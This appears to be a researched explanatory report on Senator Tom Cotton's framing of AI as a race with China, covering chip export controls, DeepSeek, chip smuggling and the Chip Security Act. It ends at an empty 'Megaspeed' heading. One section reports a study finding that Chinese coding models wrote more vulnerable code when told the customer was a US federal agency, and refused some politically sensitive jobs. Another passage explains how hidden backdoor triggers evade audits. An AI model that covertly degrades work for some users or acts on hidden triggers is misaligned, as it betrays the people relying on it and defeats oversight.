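# Tom Cotton on artificial intelligence as a national-security race with China

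## What Cotton means by an AI race with China

Tom Cotton is a Republican senator from Arkansas and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He describes artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China for military and economic power. He wants the United States to win mainly by keeping the most advanced computer chips from China. Talk of such a race is common in Washington. Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026), found Republicans using it to argue for lighter regulation and faster permits, and Democrats using it to attack the Trump administration for letting some AI chips go to China. Cotton based his version on an account of the Chinese government that fundamentally has little to do with AI.

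### Cotton's offices

Arkansas voters first elected Cotton to the Senate in 2014 and re-elected him on November 3, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Republican Tom Cotton wins reelection to U.S. Senate from Arkansas* (2026). Before entering politics, he spent five years as an Army infantry officer. He sits on the Armed Services Committee and chairs the Intelligence Committee, a post that puts him in the "Gang of Eight", the eight members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings.

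Those seats add weight to his warnings. He often tells audiences that what he has learned there is worse than what the public believes about China. That may be true, but nobody without a clearance can check it. The seats give him less power over chips than one might expect because the Senate Banking Committee handles export-control law, so he works on that subject mostly through letters, bills and resolutions. Democrats won at least a 51–49 majority in the November election, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), so a Democrat should replace him as chairman in January 2027.

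### His account of the Chinese government

Cotton published *Seven Things You Can't Say About China* in February 2025. Later that month he explained the book at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, which published the transcript as *“Seven Things You Can’t Say about China” with Senator Tom Cotton* (2025). The first thing is that China is an "evil empire", Ronald Reagan's phrase for the Soviet Union. Cotton argues that a government's nature explains its conduct. He says Xi Jinping and his colleagues are still Marxist-Leninists, and that their treatment of Uyghurs, Tibetans, Christians and Hong Kong is what one should expect from Marxist-Leninists.

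Cotton calls China a "techno-totalitarian" state with more control over its people than the Soviet government ever had. He told the audience that more than half of the world's surveillance cameras are in China and that the authorities claim they can identify any face in the country within seconds. He concludes that a government that sees everything inside its borders must answer for what its companies do. In the talk, he applied this argument to Chinese firms that sell the ingredients of fentanyl. It matters just as much for AI, because it implies that no Chinese technology company is merely a business.

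Cotton's other main premise is that China has waged an "economic world war" for decades, using subsidies, tax rebates and other state support for its companies, and that the United States joined the fight only under Donald Trump. He regards granting China permanent normal trade status, which opened its way into the World Trade Organization, as one of the worst mistakes in American history. In a Fox News Radio interview about his book *Seven Things You Can't Say About China*, he argued that the wealth from trade paid for China's military buildup and its influence inside the United States.

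Cotton argues that trade gives Beijing leverage because Americans who earn money in China learn to keep quiet. When the general manager of the Houston Rockets posted a message supporting protesters in Hong Kong, China pulled the team's merchandise and blocked basketball streams, and prominent figures in the league criticized the manager. Cotton also gave a smaller example from Arkansas, his home state. While a Chinese company was promising to build a large paper mill in the southern part of the state, the governor urged Cotton several times to meet Chinese consular officials. He refused, and the mill was never built. He said the Soviet Union had no such leverage over American business because the two economies were largely separate.

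Cotton hardly mentioned AI in the Hudson talk. He brought up DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but only to support a point about censorship on TikTok. He discussed chips in connection with Taiwan, which he said makes more than 60 percent of the world's semiconductors and more than 90 percent of the advanced ones. A war there would either destroy the factories or hand them to China, and no other producer could step in as one can with oil. He did not mention export controls. His other documents show how he gets from the nature of the regime to a policy on AI chips.

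### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip is a processor, usually made by Nvidia or AMD, that does many simple calculations at once. To train an AI model, developers link thousands of these chips in data centers and use them to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers in response to vast amounts of data. Running the finished model for users takes still more chips. "Compute" is the computing power available for both jobs. Policymakers are interested in it because chips, unlike ideas or software, have to be manufactured and shipped, and because very few companies can make the best ones.

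US export controls ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It decides on license applications and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American firms may not supply with controlled goods without a license. Some of its rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American software or machinery. These rules are essential for controlling AI chips because Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States but rely on factories in Taiwan to make them.

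### The 2021 report

Cotton wanted to use these powers against China well before chatbots made AI a popular subject. In February 2021 he released *Beat China*, a report his Senate office wrote after he led two hearings the year before. He presented it in a speech, *Cotton Unveils China Report at Reagan Institute* (2021), as a strategy for a "new Cold War". The report called for "targeted decoupling", which meant cutting economic ties with China in the sectors that matter most for national security while using public money and new trade agreements to reduce the cost. One of its four stated aims was to slow China's growth.

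On semiconductors his staff were specific:

- Ban the sale of cutting-edge chips made with American technology to every Chinese buyer, and leave older chips on sale to buyers without military ties or a place on the Entity List.
- Extend to all Chinese users the existing ban on selling chip-design software to Huawei's chip subsidiary, so that Chinese firms could not design their own replacements. Restrict chipmaking machinery too.
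- Form an export-control group with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, on the model of the committee through which Western countries limited sales to the Soviet bloc. If persuasion failed, use sanctions.
- Pay for new chip factories in the United States, and support American chip companies through the loss of Chinese customers. Most of them made at least a quarter of their sales in China.

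They also wanted to move BIS from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Commerce exists largely to promote business, and Cotton's staff thought it was hostile to using export controls aggressively.

In the two pages on AI, however, the scarce resource is data. Cotton's staff reasoned that a model is only as good as the data it learns from, and that China's 1.4 billion people and its surveillance system gave it an advantage that the United States could not take away. They proposed denying China the rest of the world's data through agreements with allies on which data to share and which to withhold. Their other proposal was to close the AI laboratories that American companies ran in China and that Chinese companies such as Baidu ran in Silicon Valley. The chapter on semiconductors describes chips as a building block of AI, but nobody in Cotton's office was yet proposing to win an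 AI race by restricting China's access to computing power.

In *Cotton calls for speedy bipartisan changes to counter many threats from China* (2021), Zack Cooper, a China analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Washington Examiner that Cotton was "pushing the envelope" toward a debate that many in both parties thought necessary. Policy soon moved toward Cotton's position. In October 2022, under President Biden, BIS began to require licenses for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 BIS added a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration dropped that May. The new administration first restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and then relented. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow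 sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS moved to case-by-case review the next month. Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) that the dispute over export controls was continuing when Trump met Xi in September 2026.

### The resolution with Senator Coons

Cotton's clearest statement on AI as a race is *S. Res. 490* (2025), a Senate resolution on American "dominance" in AI. He and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced it on November 6, 2025, in the middle of these reversals. According to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025), Trump had recently considered letting China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, an idea Coons called a "tragic mistake", and had then said on television that he would not.

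In the findings, the sponsors name talent, energy and compute as the pillars of AI dominance. They concede that China's investments have given it advantages in talent and energy, but claim a clear American lead in compute. American chipmakers and their Taiwanese partners produce millions of AI chips a year. The sponsors cite Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's estimate of at most 200,000 advanced chips for China in 2025, each far less powerful. Adjusting for quantity and quality, they estimate that American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much computing power as Chinese companies. They add that China has invested more than $200 billion since 2014 and still has to smuggle American chips or buy them legally.

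That ratio compares what the two countries' companies produce, and many American-designed chips end up abroad, some of them in China. In the press release *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), Coons's office restated it as the United States *having* 43 to 120 times more computing power than China, which the findings do not support. If Chinese firms train their models on American chips, as the sponsors believe, the gap in what each side can use must be smaller than the gap in what each side makes.

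The resolution has eight points. Several affirm that AI primacy is a national imperative, that the White House AI Action Plan is right to treat access to compute as a security matter, and that the government should keep denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The sponsors describe Chinese efforts to overtake the United States in frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, as a "clear and imminent threat", held back mainly by a shortage of compute. They want American companies to build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models in the United States, and to get cutting-edge chips ahead of buyers in China. They would let allies buy the whole American package of chips, cloud services and models, but keep its most sophisticated parts from adversaries. The last point is investment in energy and infrastructure.

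"We must do everything to protect American AI dominance from adversaries like Communist China," Cotton said in the press release. The other sponsors were Republicans Dave McCormick and Roger Wicker and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen, bringing the total to three from each party. The resolution expresses an opinion and would not bind BIS or the president even if it passed. The bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists only one action, a referral to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day of introduction. As of June 2026, the Senate had not adopted the resolution.

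### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case that Cotton makes across the book, the report and the resolution runs like this:

1. AI gives military and economic power to the country that leads in it.
2. The Chinese government would use that power against the United States.
3. The most advanced AI depends on large numbers of advanced chips.
4. American companies lead in those chips.
5. The United States should therefore guard that lead, above all by keeping the chips from China.

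Cotton argues hardest for the claim about Chinese intentions, which most of the book and nearly all of the Hudson talk support. His evidence is about surveillance, trade, fentanyl, TikTok and Taiwan. He infers from this that a government that has turned other tools against its own people and its rivals will do the same with AI. Someone who accepts his picture of the regime will easily accept that inference.

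Cotton mostly assumes that AI brings power. In 2021 his staff complained that public discussion skipped over the military uses of AI, but they moved on to data policy without naming any. The resolution's findings mention military strategy, cybersecurity and intelligence in general terms. Coons was a little more concrete in the press release, where he spoke of better Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks on American industry.

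Cotton's position has changed most on chips. In 2021 his office focused on withholding data from China, but by 2025 it had shifted to withholding computing power. The change is reasonable, given how much computing power the leading models now use, but he has not explained it. The resolution's best evidence is that leading Chinese firms still use American chips after a decade of costly efforts to replace them. This does not show that China would be unable to make up for scarce chips with the talent and energy that the sponsors say it has.

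The American lead in chips has the strongest support of the five, including numbers. But as Cotton knows well, the lead depends on factories in Taiwan, and he thinks China may try to take the island.

The conclusion needs two more premises. Controls have to keep the chips out of China in practice, which is the purpose of Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips. They also have to hurt China more than they help its own chipmakers or hurt American ones. In *Beat China*, Cotton's staff warned that Beijing might respond by speeding up its drive for self-sufficiency. They answered that the Chinese industry was far behind and that Washington should act before it matured, perhaps within a decade. The resolution omits this concern, and in it Cotton and his cosponsors state as a finding that export controls have denied China the chance to develop its own chipmaking. The controls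 may have slowed that development, but the sponsors date China's struggle from 2014, years before the main controls, so the controls cannot be the whole explanation.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer whom Mollenkamp interviewed, calls the race framing "incomplete", and Cotton's version doesn't define when the race would end. The resolution refers only to achieving and then maintaining dominance. In his introduction to *Beat China*, Cotton did name an end point for the wider contest. He wanted the Chinese Communist Party's rule to end in "breakup or the gradual mellowing", a phrase he took from the document that set American policy toward Moscow early in the Cold War. On that view, no particular model or benchmark could decide the race, and the United States would have to stay ahead until the Party's rule broke up or mellowed.

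## DeepSeek and the use of Chinese AI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company founded two years earlier by a Chinese hedge-fund manager, released an AI model called R1. The model works through a problem in steps before answering, which makes it more accurate on hard questions. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek said it had cost far less to make. The company also published R1's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, making it an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. DeepSeek's chatbot app quickly overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on the iPhone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tom Cotton asks Trump to ban China's DeepSeek from government devices*.

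R1 alarmed Washington because it came more than two years after the United States began restricting AI chip sales to China. American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they believed better models need more computing power. If a Chinese company could nearly match American models with much less, the spending looked excessive and the controls looked weak. The senators in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) disagreed about what had happened. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on Cotton's committee, asked whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek said. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, passed on a suggestion that China was lying, but added that American companies could build on the technology if it was real. Ted Cruz, also a Texas Republican, blamed the Biden administration's AI policies for holding the country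 back.

### The letter to Vought

Cotton began with a letter on February 21, 2025, to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House. He urged Vought to ban federal use of DeepSeek and all other AI tools developed in China.

In *Chairman Cotton to Director Vought* (2025), from his office, Senator Tom Cotton wrote that Chinese national-security and data laws compel companies to give the intelligence agencies any data they hold, including whatever users type into a chatbot. A cloud security firm had also found DeepSeek users' chat histories open to the public. Cotton argued that because federal employees work on economic and security policy, their questions would give Beijing advance notice of American plans. For example, an official who pasted a draft sanctions order into the app for editing would have sent it to a Chinese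 company. Cotton added that India and South Korea had already banned DeepSeek for government purposes.

DeepSeek's open database is evidence of carelessness, which is reason enough to keep government documents away from the company. Cotton offered no proof that DeepSeek ever passed anything to the Chinese government, but the case for a ban does not depend on such proof.

House members had already introduced a bill to bar DeepSeek from federal devices, as Congress did with TikTok in 2022. Agencies imposed restrictions piecemeal. Cotton said in July 2026 that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had prohibited its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and that other agencies had blocked access internally. He was still asking then, 17 months after his letter to Vought, for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models.

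### From leaks to dependence

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 29, 2026, Cotton wrote that American companies were "increasingly relying" on Chinese models and that China was pursuing an "aggressive AI diffusion strategy", meaning an effort to spread its AI among users at home and abroad (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). This was a broader concern than data leaks, which the letter does not mention.

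The market had changed a great deal since R1. In August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. Price was a large part of the appeal. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index of benchmark scores at a quarter of the price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies had been moving to cheaper Chinese models even before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

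Cotton made three proposals to Lutnick:

- Enact and enforce strict export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to keep China from the frontier and limit how many customers its companies can serve.
- Extend the existing bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models, and forbid contractors across the government to use them.
- Support an open AI ecosystem in the United States, so that customers who want a cheap model they can adapt have an American one to choose.

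Cotton thinks a country gains power when others depend on it. He wants foreign customers to build on American models because that lets the United States "set standards, norms, and dependencies". He reasons the same way about trade with China.

Cotton does not say whether the contractor ban would apply to a company's use of Chinese models only in its government work or in all its business. The broader version would reach far into the commercial market, because it would cover large federal suppliers such as Microsoft, which he says was considering DeepSeek for one of its products. He did not ask for a general ban, which the industry already opposed. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed one five days earlier, sharing an open letter signed by Meta, Microsoft and others.

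His third proposal has no budget, agency or program attached. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) had been more specific in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They proposed that the government buy open-source tools, fund research on them and give startups affordable access to computing power.

### Where "nearly 80%" comes from

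Cotton says that "nearly 80% of U.S. startups build applications on Chinese models". He attributes the figure to "one report", and a footnote in the signed copy of Cotton (2026) cites Luong's paper. Luong took the figure from an August 2025 article in The Economist and calls it a "rough estimate" by one partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

The partner was Martin Casado. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) quotes his estimate that there is an "80 per cent chance" the entrepreneurs he meets are using a Chinese open-source model. His colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault make a narrower claim, that 80 percent of developers *building with open source tools* use Chinese ones. This excludes startups that pay for a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If one startup in four built on open models, for example, about 20 percent of all startups would be using Chinese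 ones.

So the number is an investor's impression of one part of the market, and it was almost a year old when Cotton used it. He had better evidence available for the trend. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled roughly 60 percent of the text that American companies processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers switch between models, up from below 10 percent a year earlier. But OpenRouter users are often looking for low prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from a laboratory. Data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, look quite different. In Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), Ramp's economist said the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and that new buyers still chose the American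 laboratories.

Cotton's examples are real, but he oversimplifies them. Airbnb's customer-service agent does use Alibaba's Qwen, along with 12 other models, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, as the investor Tunguz noted.

### Insecure code

Cotton worries most about Cursor because defense contractors use its tools to write military software and because, he says, Chinese models "generate lower quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American". His source is *What's in America's Code* (2026), a study by Booz Allen, a large government contractor.

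Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. The testers gave each model the same programming jobs, such as building a login system or an administrator's console, and changed only the description of the customer. The instructions named a US federal agency, a bank, a Uyghur human rights group, a football fan club or no customer at all. They repeated key tests up to 15 times because a model's answers vary. According to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code*, they made 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for security flaws, partly because the models often refused the job.

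The main result compares code written for a "United States federal agency" with code written for an unnamed customer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score 130 percent higher when the code was for the agency. The scores for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also got worse, but by no more than 20 percent, while Claude's improved by 18 percent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Booz Allen called it the best performer.

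This is a serious warning about Qwen3-Coder but weak support for Cotton's sentence, because the comparison concerns a government customer rather than American users in general, and most of the effect comes from one model. The scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over many kinds of prompt, so the smallest changes may be chance. Worse for his argument, the model Cursor built on is the one that showed no effect. Cursor trained its own version, which could behave differently, but nothing in the study suggests it writes worse code for the Pentagon.

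Booz Allen also says it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and saw no backdoors in the code. The company sells security work to the government and recommends banning the models, so it has an interest in the subject. But Luong cites a related finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that DeepSeek's open models are more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Booz Allen's clearest result may be that all four Chinese models refused coding jobs for US agencies on subjects politically sensitive in Beijing but accepted matching jobs about Russia.

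### Chinese services and downloaded weights

Cotton's two letters deal with different risks, which much of the debate conflates. Text entered in DeepSeek's app goes to DeepSeek and is subject to Chinese law, but a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines need not send DeepSeek anything. Ramaswamy and Perault quote a Commerce Department agency's finding that open models can be used "without sharing data with third parties". Luong likewise ties the privacy risk to models that Chinese companies host. Cotton's argument to Vought is therefore strong against the app but weak against a downloaded copy on a secure network.

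A downloaded copy can still write insecure code or refuse to discuss Taiwan, because that behavior is in the weights. It could also contain a backdoor, as Cotton warns, which is a hidden behavior that its developers trained it to produce in response to a particular word or situation. He is right that audits give limited assurance. Engineers cannot read billions of weights the way they read a program, and their tests will miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger. But he gives no example of a backdoor in a Chinese model, and the same difficulty applies to any model from a developer one does not trust.

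DeepSeek can shut down its app, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A business that relies on those weights therefore depends on China mainly for the next version.

### What DeepSeek shows about export controls

R1 prompted a debate about whether the controls work, and Kimi K3 revived it in July 2026. One side says the controls have failed because Chinese companies built strong models under them. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as "a remarkable closing of the gap" despite the controls, and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come that close for at least another six months.

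Luong explains how a shortage of chips might have helped Chinese laboratories by forcing them to do more with less. DeepSeek popularized a design that uses only part of a model at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. Luong also argues that factories and most businesses need small, specialized models, which do not require the most advanced chips. On this view, export controls could hold back China's most advanced models and still leave much of the competition unaffected.

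David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, argued the opposite before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith (2026) pointed out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions, and that Chinese buyers go to great lengths to smuggle them. He called these "signs of a policy that is biting". Luong's figures support Feith's point about the shortage, since training xAI's Grok 4, an American model, took about 33 times as much computation as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The figures also show that Chinese companies achieved a lot with the computing power they had.

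R1 is poor evidence that China can do without American chips, because DeepSeek used them. In Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the Republican chairman of the House China committee said Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get the most out of the H800, a slower Nvidia chip that the first export controls allowed.

The later accusations are more serious. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cited a senior Trump administration official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner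 Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of them. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. Reuters repeated the claim in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment on that story.

Senator Tom Cotton cited the Blackwell story in a footnote to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), a March letter in which he and Representative Bill Huizenga called for action against chip smuggling. The accusation still rests on one anonymous official's word and similar press reports. If it is true, it helps Cotton's case for better enforcement, because DeepSeek wanted the chips enough to break the rules and the rules did not stop it. It would also make DeepSeek's later models a poor test of what effective controls would achieve.

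Neither side can observe how good Chinese models would be if their makers could buy chips freely, which would settle the matter. It is easy to attribute a Chinese model's success to smuggling and its failure to the controls. Feith adds another complication, distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers to huge numbers of questions. He says Chinese laboratories do this at scale, and chip controls do not prevent it.

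The controls are also poorly suited to stopping the diffusion that Cotton described to Lutnick. They can limit how many people DeepSeek serves from its own data centers, but they do much less to limit an American company's use of a Chinese model it has downloaded, because that company supplies the chips.

### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones depend on what is measured. Luong cites a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, excluding any that laboratories had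 not released to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

Cotton wants an American alternative, but Raschka estimated from the same scores that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. By that measure, a contractor that had to switch from Kimi to Ergo would be using a model about three months further behind.

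## Chip smuggling, Megaspeed and the Chip Security Act

Chinese companies have two ways to use AI chips that the United States will not sell them. Smugglers carry some into China, usually after a buyer in another country has ordered them. The other way is remote access, in which a company outside China installs the chips in, say, a Malaysian data center and rents them to Chinese customers over the internet.

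Smuggling chips is illegal, but renting remote access to them was generally legal until November 2026, because export controls restrict where a chip goes and a rented chip stays in Malaysia. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these rentals were allowed as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

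*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the release of Kimi K3, BIS began to map how Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad. On November 19, BIS issued a rule requiring a license for large rentals. *NVIDIA AI Chips And The Two Corridors That Remain Open* (Marinero, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers already renting more than that to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or stop.

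### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder and other employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Cotton and Huizenga described the charges in their letter to Lutnick, which Cotton's office published on March 20.

The servers allegedly went to a shell company that was the customer on paper. To fool auditors, the defendants allegedly built "dummy" servers, used hair dryers to loosen the labels on the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies. An auditor who counted machines and read labels would have found nothing wrong while the real servers were in China. A court may not accept these charges.

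Grunewald adds that a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in this case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In most of the cases he reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for.

Cotton and Huizenga listed several other smuggling cases. One group bought chips through front buyers and removed the manufacturer's labels. Another sent them through Malaysia and Thailand, and police arrested its leader days before he was due to become chief technology officer of a cloud company. Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying paperwork.

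Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Fortune reported that he argued the newest systems weigh nearly two tons and are too big to smuggle easily. But smugglers with false paperwork can ship them by ordinary freight. By December 2026, Huang had told Congress that smuggling still occurred through complex supply chains, according to Marinero.

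### How much of China's compute is involved

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The "probably" matters, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies seldom publish their customer lists. Estimates of smuggling alone vary widely:

- CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.
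- Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.
- Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and got the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It warns that some allegations may be false or exaggerated and that other cases never came to light.
- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, that would be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

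Some of these estimates share material. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of it in one of its own calculations. Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

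Epoch AI's total equals about a quarter of the computing power that China made itself or imported legally, so if every allegation were true, smuggled chips would be about a fifth of the computing power inside China. For Grunewald's "almost half" to also be right, Chinese companies would have to be renting more computing power abroad than they smuggle in. That matters for Cotton's bill, which targets smuggling.

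### What the Chip Security Act would require

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025, and Huizenga leads the House version. Senator Tom Cotton's office, in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), set out what the Commerce Department would have to do:

- Within six months of the bill becoming law, require export-controlled chips, or the products containing them, to have a way of verifying their location.
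- Require exporters to tell BIS when chips have left their intended location or when someone has tried to tamper with them.
- Study other security mechanisms with the Defense Department within a year, and require them over the following years if appropriate. The two departments would review the latest mechanisms annually for three years.
- Recommend each year, also for three years, how to make export controls more flexible so that chips can go to more countries.

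Cotton says better checks would let the United States sell more chips abroad, because BIS could approve a sale to Malaysia with less fear that the chips would end up in China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that it gives Commerce a year instead of six months and allows "periodic on-site audits" in place of an electronic check. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that predictable inspections give cheaters time to move things. The Super Micro charges support her objection because, if prosecutors are right, the defendants had built their dummy servers for that kind of visit.

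### Checking a chip's location by response time

The electronic method that supporters favor relies on the speed of light. Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shenzhen, in southern China, is some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and another 13 to return. A chip that answers over fiber in under 26 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. If it answers in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometers of the server. (Radio signals travel faster than light in fiber, so a cautious inspector would lower the limit for Shenzhen to about 17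 milliseconds.)

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been smuggled, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a busy network or an indirect cable route. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply can confirm an honest exporter's account, while a slow one can only raise suspicion. A chip that has stayed in Hanoi, about 2,200 kilometers from Singapore, could easily fail the 26-millisecond test, so the inspector would need a server closer to it.

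The method also depends on smugglers being unable to copy the key. If one could copy it onto a computer in Johor, that computer could respond in place of a chip in China.

### Objections and replies

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the bill would make American chips less secure. Customers in the United States and allied countries use the same chips, so a hacker who broke into the location system might learn where sensitive government computers are, or disable them. He compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip the next year.

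O'Grady also warns of a "kill switch", because Commerce and Defense would have to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. It is fair to worry that the departments might later require one, but a chip can answer a timed message without anyone being able to turn it off. The Clipper comparison is even weaker when applied to timing, because the server estimates roughly how far away the chip is without reading the user's data.

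*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill does not prescribe a technology and that companies, not the government, would show where their chips are. It says working prototypes already run on Nvidia chips and that Nvidia agrees it could verify locations with software. That partly answers the objection about cost. O'Grady expects extra components and higher power use, but a software check would use security features the chips already have. Someone would still have to run the servers and follow up on suspicious responses.

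The concern that foreign buyers may distrust American chips is harder to dismiss. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors. Cotton would hardly mind the loss of Chinese customers, but he would mind losing buyers in Southeast Asia, because he and Huizenga want the world's computing infrastructure "built on American technology". O'Grady thinks some countries might turn to Chinese suppliers instead.

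The sponsors concede that "no tool is foolproof". They argue that American companies could sell with "greater peace of mind" and enter new markets if they could show where their chips were. Cotton had already suggested a trial in a letter to Lutnick on October 30, 2025, released by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025). He proposed working with willing companies to put software and firmware checks on chips bound for Malaysia, with faster customs clearance as a possible reward. He also wanted to help Malaysian officials find out who really owned new data center companies.

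A location check cannot show who is using a chip. As O'Grady says, a chip in a Singapore server might be used by Google or by a Chinese shell company. The check would also pass every chip that a Chinese company rents abroad, because those chips are where they should be. Ownership and rental both became central to the Megaspeed case.

### Megaspeed

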